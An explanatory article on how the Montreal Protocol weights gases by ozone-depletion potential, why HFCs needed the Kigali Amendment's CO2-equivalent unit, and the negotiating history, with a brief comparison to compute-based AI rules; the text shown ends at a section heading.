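# The Kigali Amendment's change of unit, from ozone depletion to CO2 equivalents, and what it offers AI rules

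## How the Montreal Protocol counts gases, and why HFCs counted as zero

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits how much of certain industrial gases each country may make and use. The gases were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and fire extinguishers. The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Its limits apply to weighted totals of the gases, and for three decades each gas was weighted only by how much ozone it destroys. In October 2016 a meeting of the parties in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but do warm the climate. Every HFC counted as zero on the old scale, so the Kigali Amendment added a second unit for HFCs, the CO2 equivalent, and kept the first for the older gases.

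### How the gases destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. If all the ozone in the atmosphere sank to the Earth's surface, it would form a layer only about three millimetres thick. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) consist of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. They react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, which helped make them good refrigerants. It also means that leaked CFCs stay in the air while winds spread them around the globe and slowly carry them up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them down and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone as a catalyst, without being used up. One chlorine atom destroys many thousands of ozone molecules, according to the 2022 question-and-answer guide to the ozone layer on the website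 of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Bromine, the active element in the fire-fighting gases known as halons, is about 60 times as destructive as chlorine, atom for atom.

Industry replaced CFCs with three other families of gases, more or less in succession. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but part of any release breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere, so they do less harm to ozone. HFCs do no harm to ozone because they contain neither chlorine nor bromine. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), the newest family, don't harm ozone either, and they warm the climate very little.

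### What the treaty limits

The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. *Article 2*, in the 1987 wording published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set the first timetable. It froze each party's CFCs at their 1986 level, then lowered the limit to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. It required only a freeze for halons. Later meetings turned the halving of CFCs into a full phase-out, by 1996 for developed countries and by 2010 for developing ones.

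Each ceiling applies separately to production and to consumption. UNEP's *Article 1*, as now in force, defines production as the amount a party makes, minus what it destroys by approved technologies and what its factories use up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals. Recycled gas does not count as production. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports, so it measures supply rather than emissions. A party that makes 5,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in a year, imports 1,000 and exports 2,000 has consumed 4,000 tonnes, whether the gas escapes within a month or stays sealed in refrigerators for twenty years. Gas inside finished products is also excluded, so a country that imports a refrigerator containing CFC-12 adds nothing to its consumption. That gas was counted in the country where the manufacturer obtained it.

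The treaty's aim, according to its preamble, is to control total global emissions, so consumption was a proxy for emissions from the start. It was a sensible proxy because gas comes from a limited number of chemical plants and crosses borders through customs, whereas leaks come from millions of appliances that nobody meters. NOAA observes that most uses end in a release to the air, so limiting supply also limits emissions after a delay.

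### The calculated level

A ceiling on a group of gases requires some way of adding them up. The treaty does this with the ozone-depletion potential (ODP), which is the ozone a kilogram of a gas destroys, relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of exactly 1. Tonnes multiplied by ODP give ODP-tonnes, and under UNEP's *Article 3* each party adds these together, group by group, to find its calculated level:

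**calculated level of a group = Σ (tonnes of each gas × ODP of that gas)**

The party works out this sum for production, imports and exports, then adds the first two and subtracts the third to get its calculated level of consumption. Since 1993 it may not subtract exports to countries outside the treaty.

A party that consumed 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1.0) and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8) in 1986, for example, had a calculated level of (1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 ODP-tonnes. The freeze held it to that total but not to the same mix of gases. It could cut CFC-11 to 600 tonnes and raise CFC-113 to 1,000 and still be at 1,400 ODP-tonnes, even though its physical tonnage would rise from 1,500 to 1,600. Each tonne of CFC-11 it gave up allowed another 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. When the ceiling fell by half, to 700 ODP-tonnes, the party could choose which gas to cut first, and would presumably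 begin with whatever was cheapest to replace.

This exchange works only within a group. Halons are a separate group with their own ceiling, so cutting them makes no room for more CFCs, even though halon-1301 has an ODP of 10, which makes a tonne of it equivalent to ten tonnes of CFC-11.

The weights are scientific estimates that the treaty turns into fixed legal numbers. A footnote to the first annex in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019), an edition of the treaty text, describes them as estimates based on existing knowledge, subject to periodic revision. In 1995 the parties lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For many of the rarer HCFCs the treaty gives only a range, and parties must use the highest value.

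That revision did not change the tonnage of methyl bromide that a party could use. Methyl bromide is the only gas in its annex, so the new weight reduced both a party's current level and its baseline (the past level from which its percentage limits are calculated) by a seventh. In a group of one gas, the weight cancels out unless it is zero.

### Global warming potential

Like ODP, global warming potential (GWP) is a relative measure. It is the warming effect of a kilogram of a gas over 100 years, relative to that of a kilogram of CO2. The treaty's values come from the 2007 Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to *Introduction to the Kigali Amendment*, a fact sheet from OzonAction, a UNEP programme that helps developing countries comply with the treaty. The amendment, which UNEP publishes as *Annex I*, added GWPs to the treaty's annexes, next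 to the ODPs where a gas has one.

| Gas | Family | ODP | GWP (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | CFC | 1.0 | 4,750 |
| CFC-12 | CFC | 1.0 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | HCFC | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HCFC-141b | HCFC | 0.11 | 725 |
| HFC-134a | HFC | 0 | 1,430 |
| HFC-125 | HFC | 0 | 3,500 |

Annex F, the treaty's list of HFCs, has no column for ozone depletion potential (ODP). HFCs have an ODP of zero because they contain no chlorine or bromine to start the catalytic cycle that destroys ozone.

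The two scales rank the gases differently. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have the same ODP, but CFC-12 has more than twice the GWP. HCFC-141b destroys twice as much ozone as HCFC-22 but causes well under half the warming. The climate effect of changing refrigerants therefore depends on which gas replaces which. A manufacturer that switches from CFC-12 to HFC-134a cuts the GWP of each kilogram by 87 per cent. Switching from HCFC-22 to HFC-410A, a common blend with a GWP of 2,088 according to OzonAction, raises it by 15 per cent. Switching from HCFC-22 to HFC-404A, another blend, with a GWP of 3,922, more than doubles it. All three changes look equally good in ODP-tonnes because each takes the figure to zero.

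ODP is still a reasonable measure of ozone loss, and the limits based on it have worked. NOAA reports that the chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by 11 per cent from its 1993 peak to 2020, and the bromine by 15 per cent from its 1999 peak. Chlorine fell even though the contribution from HCFCs nearly tripled, as expected when parties replace strong ozone depleters with weak ones. The size of the Antarctic ozone hole is a noisier measure of progress. In 2026 the hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report on findings by NOAA and NASA. The researchers attributed this to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been at their 2000 peak.

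### Why the old formula could not limit HFCs

The original wording of UNEP's *Article 3* weighted gases only by ODP. HFC-134a has an ODP of zero, so any amount of it counts as zero ODP-tonnes. If the parties had added HFCs to the treaty's lists without changing the formula, each party's baseline would also have been zero, and so would a limit set at 80 or 50 per cent of that baseline. Every party would have complied at any tonnage of HFCs.

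Even the treaty's strictest wording would not have limited HFCs. To end the use of HCFCs in developing countries, UNEP's *Article 5* requires that the calculated level "does not exceed zero". A party could have met the same requirement for HFCs while producing any amount of them, because HFCs counted as zero.

Placing HFCs in the same group as HCFCs, where the parties already had a ceiling above zero, would not have restricted their use. Every tonne of HCFC-22 that a party replaced with an HFC would have lowered its calculated level by 0.055 ODP-tonnes, and the HFC would have added nothing back. The parties also could not have corrected the weight, as they did with methyl bromide, because zero is the correct ODP for HFCs.

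GWPs in Annex F run from 53 to 14,800, so a party could have met a limit in plain tonnes by giving up the weakest gases and keeping the strongest. If the purpose was to limit warming and still let parties choose among gases, the Amendment had to weight each gas by its warming effect.

### Two classes of party, and two ways to change the treaty

The treaty divides its members into Article 5 parties and non-Article 5 parties. An Article 5 party is a developing country whose consumption of the original CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per head when the treaty took effect for it, or at any time between then and the start of 1999. This limit is a calculated level, so the kilograms are weighted. UNEP's *Article 5* gave these countries ten extra years to meet the first controls. Their consumption could grow in the meantime, but only up to the same 0.3 kilograms per head.

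The parties negotiated separate dates for gases controlled later. Article 5 parties had to freeze their HCFCs in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010, and must cut them to zero in 2030, apart from a small allowance, mainly for servicing old equipment. The end date for non-Article 5 parties was 2020. When the parties met in Kigali in 2016, much of the developing world had only begun to phase out HCFCs. Article 5 parties can also draw on the Multilateral Fund, created in 1990, which pays the extra costs of compliance. In 2023 the parties agreed to replenish it with just under 1 billion US dollars, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025), a record of the treaty's annual meeting.

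The parties can change the treaty by adjustment or by amendment. An adjustment changes the limits, dates or weights for gases already in the annexes. Under the present text of UNEP's *Article 2*, the secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that they include a majority of the Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others voting. The 1987 text instead required the two thirds to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled gases, which favoured the large users. Once adopted, an adjustment binds all parties, and it normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

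An amendment adds new obligations, such as limits on a gas that no annex yet contains, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. HFCs were in no annex before 2016, so they could be added only by this slower route. The Kigali Amendment needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 January 2019. For a country that joins later, it takes effect ninety days after the country deposits its ratification. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the amendment had 169 ratifications by November 2025, compared with 197 for each earlier amendment. Now that the annexes contain GWPs, the parties can revise those values by adjustment, without new ratifications.

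Some AI rules also measure a stand-in for harm. They count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a model can become more dangerous without more training compute, a limit on compute will not capture the change, much as a limit in ODP-tonnes would not have captured HFCs.

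## How HFCs came under an ozone treaty

The parties to the Montreal Protocol regulated HFCs because the treaty's own limits had created much of the demand for them. In the 1980s the urgent task was to replace CFCs. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, a review article, the warming effect of HFCs seemed "low enough" at the time, since most of them have much lower GWPs than the CFCs they replaced. That comparison was per kilogram, and did not account for how much HFC the world would come to use or for the later switch from HCFCs to HFC blends with higher GWPs.

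By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Most of the growth came from HFCs replacing CFCs and HCFCs, and the rest from the rising number of refrigerators and air conditioners.

### Projections of HFC emissions

The case for limits depended on forecasts, because HFCs were still a small part of global greenhouse gas emissions. In 2007 the three most important ones, HFC-134a, HFC-125 and HFC-143a, added about 0.3 billion tonnes of CO2e in total. Velders, Fahey and colleagues (2009), in *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing*, projected HFC emissions to 2050 without new controls. The five scientists worked for Dutch and US government agencies and for DuPont, a chemical company that made refrigerants.

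They began with HCFC consumption in developing countries, which had grown by about 20 per cent a year since 1989. They assumed that from 2013 demand for the same uses would grow in line with the economy, by 3.8 to 6.3 per cent a year. The treaty would let HCFCs meet less and less of this demand, and they assumed that developing countries would fill the gap with the same replacements that developed countries had chosen. For HCFC-22 that meant 55 per cent HFC-410A, 35 per cent HFC-404A and 10 per cent technologies that use no fluorocarbons. In their projection, growth in each use stopped once HFC consumption per head reached the level projected for the United States in 2020.

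At the treaty's GWPs, this pattern of replacement makes the climate problem worse. The HCFC mix that developing countries were using was about two thirds HCFC-22, and 1,000 tonnes of it equals roughly 1.50 million tonnes of CO2e. In the 2009 scenario, other technologies replace 23 per cent of the mix and HFCs replace the rest. Those HFCs equal about 1.86 million tonnes of CO2e, which is 24 per cent more, even though the quantity of gas is smaller.

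Velders and colleagues then converted consumption into emissions. They treated the gas inside equipment as a bank that grows with each year's consumption and leaks at a constant rate:

**emissions in a year = leak rate × bank**

**change in the bank = consumption − emissions**

The leak rate for HFC-125, a component of both blends, was 13 per cent a year. If a factory puts 100 tonnes into new air conditioners and nobody refills them, 13 tonnes escape in the first year and about 11 in the second. After five years half the gas is in the atmosphere.

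The result for 2050 was 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of CO2e a year, equal to 9 to 19 per cent of the CO2 emissions projected for that year without climate policy. Earlier scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had put HFCs at only 1.3 to 2.3 billion tonnes. The new figure was higher partly because HFC use had already exceeded the levels in those scenarios, and partly because they had assumed HFC-134a for most of the uses where industry was choosing the stronger blends.

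*Future atmospheric abundances and climate forcings* (Velders, Fahey and colleagues, 2015) repeated the exercise in more detail, with eleven regions instead of two and thirteen uses instead of three. The range for 2050 fell to between 4.0 and 5.3 billion tonnes. The main reasons were new economic projections and a different treatment of market saturation, the point at which people have all the cooling equipment they want. China already used about twice as much HCFC per head as developing countries in general, so its demand levelled off early in the new model. Without any saturation in developing countries, the range would have been 5.0 to 8.9 billion tonnes, close to the 2009 result. The forecast therefore depended heavily on a guess about how much cooling people in Asia, Africa and Latin America would eventually want.

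The 2015 study also distinguished HFC growth due to replacing HCFCs from growth in existing HFC uses. In developing countries, replacing HCFCs accounted for about three times as much of the projected increase by 2050 as growth in existing uses did. This is the clearest evidence that the ozone treaty was driving the expected warming from HFCs.

Velders, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, estimated HFC emissions for 2017 to 2019 from air samples and found them about 20 per cent below the 2015 forecast. The largest gap, about 40 per cent, was in HFC-143a, an ingredient of HFC-404A. European companies had moved away from HFC-404A before a ban required them to. The forecast for China had also relied on consumption figures that did not subtract exports. Those figures gave 6,400 tonnes of HFC-143a for 2013, whereas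 a later estimate gave 800.

| Projection | Controls assumed | HFC emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes of CO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC scenarios, 2000 | None specific to HFCs | 1.3–2.3 |
| Velders and colleagues, 2009 | Policies existing in 2009 | 5.5–8.8 |
| Velders and colleagues, 2015 | No new controls | 4.0–5.3 |
| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | National policies, without Kigali | 1.9–3.6 |
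| Velders and colleagues, 2022 | National policies and Kigali | 0.9–1.0 |

The negotiators in Kigali had only the information in the first three rows. The last two rows reduce the amendment's estimated benefit. Velders and colleagues estimated in 2022 that HFCs would add 0.28 to 0.44°C to global warming by 2100 without any controls, 0.14 to 0.31°C with national policies alone, and about 0.04°C with the amendment as well. By these estimates, the amendment avoids 0.10 to 0.27°C of warming beyond what national policies would avoid. The Ozone Secretariat still uses the older figure of up to 0.5°C. Its draft also puts HFC emissions at 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 and cites the 2022 study, although Velders and colleagues put them at only about 0.8 billion in 2019.

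### The 2007 decision and the first proposals

The parties considered climate in their decisions before anyone proposed limiting HFCs. In September 2007, at the treaty's twentieth-anniversary meeting, they agreed to phase out HCFCs faster. Under the old timetable, developing countries could have kept their HCFC consumption at the 2015 level until 2040. The new timetable required them to cut it by 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020 and 67.5 per cent by 2025. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* records that the parties made this change by adjustment, which bound them all without ratification.

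HCFCs are greenhouse gases too, and one estimate put the benefit of the faster timetable at 12 to 15 billion tonnes of CO2e in avoided HCFC emissions, but the benefit depended on what replaced them. In paragraph 9 of the decision, the parties encouraged one another to choose alternatives that would minimise environmental impacts, "in particular impacts on climate", in the words of the Ozone Secretariat. They set no limit on the alternatives. In 2009, Velders and colleagues added up emissions of CFCs, HCFCs and HFCs and found that the faster phase-out would slightly increase the total between 2020 and 2050, by up to 0.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year. It brought forward the switch to HFCs without steering anyone towards gases with lower GWPs.

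Two island states, the Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius, then proposed to control HFCs directly. Their amendment would have phased down HFCs with high GWPs and promoted the destruction of old ozone-depleting gases still in equipment and storage, the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported in early May 2009 (IISD, 2009). The United States, Canada and Mexico followed with a similar proposal on HFCs, according to a press release from the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, which campaigned for the islands' plan (IGSD, *Island Nation's climate strategy advances at Montreal Protocol meeting*, 2011).

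Discussions began in July 2009, when the Ozone Secretariat held two workshops in Geneva for ozone and climate negotiators, followed by a meeting of the treaty's working group. Delegates praised the meeting's open and constructive dialogue, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–18 July 2009* (2009). That November, the full meeting of the parties in Port Ghalib, Egypt, did not adopt the proposal. Delegates expected it to come up again, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2009* (2009), and it did for the next seven years.

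European governments at first wanted to defer the question to the climate negotiations, according to IGSD. They changed their position during 2009, and by the end of the Port Ghalib meeting all 27 EU members had offered the islands their support, as had Japan, Australia and New Zealand.

### Which treaty should govern HFCs

The main objection was that HFCs belonged in another treaty. According to IISD's summary of a 2012 working group meeting, India, Cuba, China, Brazil and others expressed concern that HFCs were "outside the ambit of the Montreal Protocol". The parties could not even agree to form a contact group, a smaller group that negotiates a text in detail.

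The objection had a sound basis. The Montreal Protocol exists to protect the ozone layer, and HFCs have an ODP of zero. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, already covered greenhouse gases, and its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 listed HFCs among the six gases or groups of gases it would limit. Several provisions of both climate treaties apply to greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", which left CFCs and HCFCs to the ozone treaty and other greenhouse gases to the climate treaties. This wording did not settle the matter, because the parties to the Montreal Protocol could change that division by adding HFCs to the gases it controls.

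The choice of treaty also determined which countries would have to act. The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets only for developed countries. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries also accept binding limits, with later dates and financial help. For India or China, moving HFCs to the ozone treaty meant accepting a limit on a greenhouse gas that the climate regime had not required. IGSD pointed to a less principled motive, the large profits both countries had earned by selling climate credits for HFC-23, a by-product of HCFC-22 factories. Even if those profits influenced their governments, that would not refute the legal objection.

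Supporters replied that the parties were responsible for the effects of their own treaty. Micronesia's delegate told the 2012 meeting that the HCFC phase-out had caused the rise in HFCs, and that it would be "immoral" to pass the problem to the climate convention. This argument was partly moral, but the projections supported the factual claim behind it.

They also drew a legal argument from the Vienna Convention of 1985, the framework agreement under which governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Its parties must protect people and the environment from the adverse effects of activities that modify the ozone layer, and it defines adverse effects to include changes in climate. The Ozone Secretariat cites this duty as the legal justification for the amendment.

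The argument is weakest when it considers HFCs alone, because they hardly affect the ozone layer. Velders and colleagues note only a small indirect loss of ozone, caused by the warming from HFCs. The argument is stronger when it considers the whole replacement of CFCs and HCFCs, since the parties ordered that replacement and HFCs are one of its consequences. The 2007 decision also supported the argument, because every party, including those that later objected, had already accepted that the choice of substitutes should take climate into account. But encouraging countries to choose well is very different from limiting what they use, and a reasonable lawyer could have taken either side. No court ruled on the question, and the parties settled it themselves by adopting the amendment.

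The parties added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol without removing them from the climate treaties. Once HFCs were "controlled by the Montreal Protocol", countries might have argued that they no longer had to report or reduce them under the climate convention. To prevent this, Article III of the Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* states that the amendment is not intended to exempt HFCs from the commitments in Articles 4 and 12 of the climate convention, or in Articles 2, 5, 7 and 10 of the Kyoto Protocol. These articles cover policies to reduce emissions, national emission inventories and reporting. A country that belongs to both regimes therefore reports its HFC production and consumption under the ozone regime and its HFC emissions under the climate regime. Opponents could accept the amendment without conceding that HFCs no longer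 fell under the climate convention.

### Why the parties limited supply instead of emissions

The climate treaties count gases when they are emitted, while the Montreal Protocol counts them when they are produced or imported. In 2009 IGSD observed that no treaty regulated the production and consumption of HFCs, although the Kyoto Protocol covered their emissions.

Velders and colleagues pointed out that HFC supply, too, was easier to police than leaks. Emissions data were also incomplete, because only developed countries reported their HFC emissions to the climate convention every year. From 2014 to 2018, these reports accounted for about half of the global emissions that Velders and colleagues inferred from air samples. Most of the rest came from developing countries, which did not have to submit annual reports and where nearly all the future growth would occur.

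The one advantage of limiting emissions is speed. A government that requires better seals and the recovery of old gas reduces leaks at once, whereas a limit on new supply leaves the existing bank to leak for years. The 2009 study cites a comparison of the two policies for refrigeration and air conditioning in Germany, which found that containment worked better in the short term but limits on consumption could achieve more in the long term. If a government limits only leaks, manufacturers can keep filling new equipment with HFCs, and the bank generally keeps growing. Falling limits on consumption give manufacturers a reason to develop equipment that doesn't use HFCs.

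Velders and colleagues also compared several possible policies. They modelled a freeze on HFC consumption in 2014 for developed countries and in 2024 for developing ones, followed by annual cuts of 4 per cent of the frozen level. This would have avoided 70 to 113 billion tonnes of CO2e between 2013 and 2050. The cuts proposed in a 2008 US Senate bill, which would have lowered American HFC consumption by 70 per cent, would have avoided only 10 to 11 billion. A worldwide ban on high-GWP gases in car air conditioners would have avoided 6 to 8 billion. Most of the benefit came from including developing countries, and the Montreal Protocol already had a way to include them.

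A limit on supply is practical only if users can switch to something else. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the Montreal Protocol's method suited HFCs better than the climate regime's did because substitutes existed for many HFC uses. No similarly easy substitution was available to cut CO2 from power stations and vehicles.

### How the parties reached agreement

Limits on HFCs required an amendment. The Vienna Convention allows two thirds of the parties voting to adopt one if they cannot reach consensus, but an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so supporters could not simply outvote the objectors. Velders and colleagues expected China to produce 31 per cent of the world's HFC emissions by 2050, and India and the rest of Asia another 23 per cent. Without these countries' consent, an amendment would have left much of the world's HFC emissions uncontrolled.

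The politics began to shift in 2013, when China and the United States pledged to work together to phase down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. The G20 group of large economies then added its support, and 54 African countries endorsed formal negotiations in 2015. Negotiators had four proposals to consider that year, from North America, the Pacific islands, the European Union and India. India had questioned the treaty's authority over HFCs three years earlier, so its proposal implied that the remaining disagreement was about the terms of a phase-down.

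The 2015 study estimated that HFC emissions between 2015 and 2050 would total 91 to 105 billion tonnes of CO2e without an amendment. The North American proposal would have avoided 60 to 75 billion tonnes of this. The Indian proposal would have avoided only 25 to 36 billion, mainly because its controls on developing countries would not have started until 2031.

In November 2015 the parties met in Dubai and agreed to work within the Montreal Protocol towards an HFC amendment in 2016. The decision, which delegates called the Dubai Pathway, put developing countries' concerns first. A contact group would look for solutions on issues such as funding, flexibility and hot climates before it negotiated the amendment. By agreeing to work "within the Montreal Protocol", the objectors in practice gave up the argument that HFCs belonged only in the climate regime.

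The amendment extended the Multilateral Fund to HFCs, so that Article 5 parties could claim the agreed extra costs of meeting the new limits. They cannot claim costs that another source pays for. The ozone treaty could offer this funding from the start because the Fund already existed. By July 2026, the Fund had approved about 172 million dollars for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries.

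The dispute over dates ended in a compromise with four timetables. Earlier controls had usually distinguished only between Article 5 parties and the rest. The Kigali Amendment divides each class again:

| Parties | First limit, as a share of the baseline | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most non-Article 5 parties | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Five non-Article 5 parties in eastern Europe and central Asia | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
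| Most Article 5 parties | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| Ten Article 5 parties with very hot climates, including India | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

The ten countries in the last row, all in the Middle East or South Asia, had a technical reason to ask for more time, since some substitutes available in 2016 worked less well at high outdoor temperatures. These countries do not have to cut below their baselines until 2032, and they may also qualify for exemptions where they lack suitable alternatives. India, which had proposed no controls before 2031, thus accepted a freeze in 2028 but no cuts until 2032. The parties also delayed until 2033 a ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment, which gave reluctant governments longer to decide whether to join.

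These dates were credible because by 2015 manufacturers were already selling substitutes for HFCs in car air conditioning and in commercial and industrial refrigeration. The European Union, the United States and Japan had also passed laws that required some users to adopt them. Velders and colleagues calculated what would happen if every country used the technologies needed to comply with one of these laws, with developing countries following five years later. By 2050 HFC emissions would be 50 to 65 per cent lower than without controls. The cumulative cut in consumption would be between half and two thirds of what the North American proposal required, depending on the law. The rest would have to come from uses where HFCs were harder to replace, including air conditioning in buildings, which the US rules did not yet cover. This helps explain why the parties agreed to phase HFCs down to 15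 or 20 per cent of the baseline and set no end date, although they had set one for CFCs and for HCFCs.

Industry had also helped to make the case for limits. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist who co-wrote the 2009 study, had spoken at the parties' meeting in Doha in 2008 on the potential climate benefits of a global agreement to cap and reduce HFCs. He also co-wrote the 2015 study, by which time he worked at Chemours, another chemical company. A falling limit on HFCs was likely to expand the market for any company with a substitute to sell, though one scientist's work does not show what the whole industry wanted. Europe's move away from HFC-404A ahead of the legal deadline suggests that some users of the gases were also ready to change.

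On the morning of 15 October 2016, after negotiating through the night in Kigali, delegates agreed to limit HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, seven years after Micronesia and Mauritius first asked them to. They used the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention.

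## How a CO2-equivalent level is calculated

The negotiators in Kigali kept the treaty's existing method of adding up gases and added a second one for HFCs. A party multiplies its tonnes of each HFC by the gas's global warming potential (GWP) and adds up the results. The calculation for CFCs works the same way but uses ozone-depleting potential instead of GWP. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide which GWPs to use, when to change them, and what to do about gases that have none.

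### Two rules in one article

Article 3 of the treaty, on the calculation of control levels, now has two paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, a party multiplies its tonnes of each gas by the ODP in Annex A, B, C or E, "except as otherwise specified in paragraph 2", in UNEP's text. Those four annexes contain the CFCs, halons, HCFCs, methyl bromide and other ozone depleters. HFCs are in Annex F, and paragraph 2 supplies their weight. A party that calculates a level in CO2 equivalents must use the GWPs printed in the treaty's annexes, whatever newer values scientists have published:

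**calculated level of HFCs (tonnes of CO2e) = Σ (tonnes of each HFC × GWP of that HFC)**

Consumption is still production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes no HFCs, imports 3,000 tonnes of HFC-134a (GWP 1,430) and 500 tonnes of HFC-125 (GWP 3,500), and exports 200 tonnes of the HFC-134a. Multiplying each tonnage by its GWP gives imports of 4,290,000 + 1,750,000 = 6,040,000 tonnes of CO2e and exports of 286,000, so the country's consumption is 5,754,000 tonnes of CO2e. HFC-125 makes up 14 per cent of the imported tonnage but 29 per cent of the imported CO2e.

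It would be wrong to describe the amendment as a switch from ODP-tonnes to CO2e. The amendment gave CFC-12 a GWP of 10,900, for example, but set no limit on it in CO2e. The treaty now keeps two separate accounts, and a gas consumed this year appears in one of them or in neither:

| 1,000 tonnes consumed | In the ozone account (ODP-tonnes) | In the HFC account (tonnes of CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1,000 | – |
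| HCFC-22 | 55 | – |
| HFC-134a | – | 1,430,000 |
| HFC-32 | – | 675,000 |
| HFO-1234yf | – | – |

A country's HCFC and HFC levels are calculated separately, so a cut in one gives no credit toward the other. If a country replaces 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 with 1,000 tonnes of the blend HFC-410A, its HCFC level falls by 55 ODP-tonnes and its HFC level rises by about 2.09 million tonnes of CO2e. The net increase in warming effect is only about 0.28 million tonnes of CO2e, because HCFC-22 is also a strong greenhouse gas. The negotiators allowed for such replacements by adding part of each country's old HCFC baseline to its HFC baseline. This is the main reason the HCFCs in Annex C have GWPs. The CFCs have them because the old HCFC baselines of developed countries include a small share of their 1989 CFC consumption.

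Parties also use CO2e when they trade production rights. One country may transfer part of its permitted production to another if their combined production stays within their combined limits. For example, a country that gives up 675,000 tonnes of CO2e, enough to make 1,000 tonnes of HFC-32, lets its partner make about 193 tonnes of HFC-125. The texts differ slightly on which transfers the GWP rule covers. The amendment in UNEP's *Annex I* applies the rule to paragraph 5 bis of Article 2, on transfers of HCFC consumption, while the consolidated Article 3 refers to paragraph 5, on transfers of production. The consolidated version makes better sense because only paragraph 5 mentions the HFC limits.

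Although the treaty otherwise focuses on supply, the amendment requires parties to report emissions of HFC-23 from each plant that generates it while making HCFCs or HFCs. These emissions include gas that escapes from leaks, vents and destruction equipment, but not gas that the plant captures for use, storage or destruction. HFC-23 has a GWP of 14,800, the highest in Annex F, so a release of 100 tonnes counts as 1.48 million tonnes of CO2e.

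### R-410A and HFC-32

Annex F lists single gases, but much of the trade in HFCs is in blends. To find the GWP of a blend, a party averages the GWPs of its components in proportion to their mass, as OzonAction's *The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* explains. R-410A, the refrigerant industry's name for HFC-410A, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125 by mass. For 1,000 tonnes of it, the calculation is:

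**(500 × 675) + (500 × 3,500) = 337,500 + 1,750,000 = 2,087,500 tonnes of CO2e**

If a manufacturer instead fills its air conditioners with 1,000 tonnes of pure HFC-32, the total falls to 675,000 tonnes of CO2e. The country's counted level drops by 68 per cent even though the tonnage is the same, an improvement that would not show up in ODP-tonnes or plain tonnes.

A limit in CO2e also allows the amount of refrigerant to grow, even to triple, as long as its average GWP falls fast enough. At the old total of 2,087,500 tonnes of CO2e, the country could use almost 3,100 tonnes of HFC-32. This flexibility matters a good deal for countries where millions of people are buying their first air conditioner.

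If a country's baseline consists entirely of R-410A, ignoring the HCFC component, and its tonnage stays the same, a limit of 20 per cent of the baseline requires an average GWP of at most about 418. A limit of 15 per cent requires at most about 313. Switching to HFC-32, which has a GWP of 675, would not meet either limit. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, warned the treaty's negotiators of this in its 2017 briefing *Building a Strong Foundation for Continued Success*. It feared that countries would settle on HFCs with middling GWPs and then have to pay for another change of technology later. The warning is correct for a country with steady or growing demand, but such a country may still reasonably choose HFC-32 first if the alternatives are not ready and the interim limits leave room for it.

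The calculation for a blend also depends on accurate paperwork. If an importer declares 100 tonnes of "refrigerant" without further detail, the customs office cannot calculate the CO2e level. It needs to know the blend's exact composition and which components are listed in Annex F. A blend of equal parts HFC-134a and HFO-1234yf counts as 715 tonnes of CO2e per tonne, because Annex F lists only the HFC.

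### Why the weights are fixed

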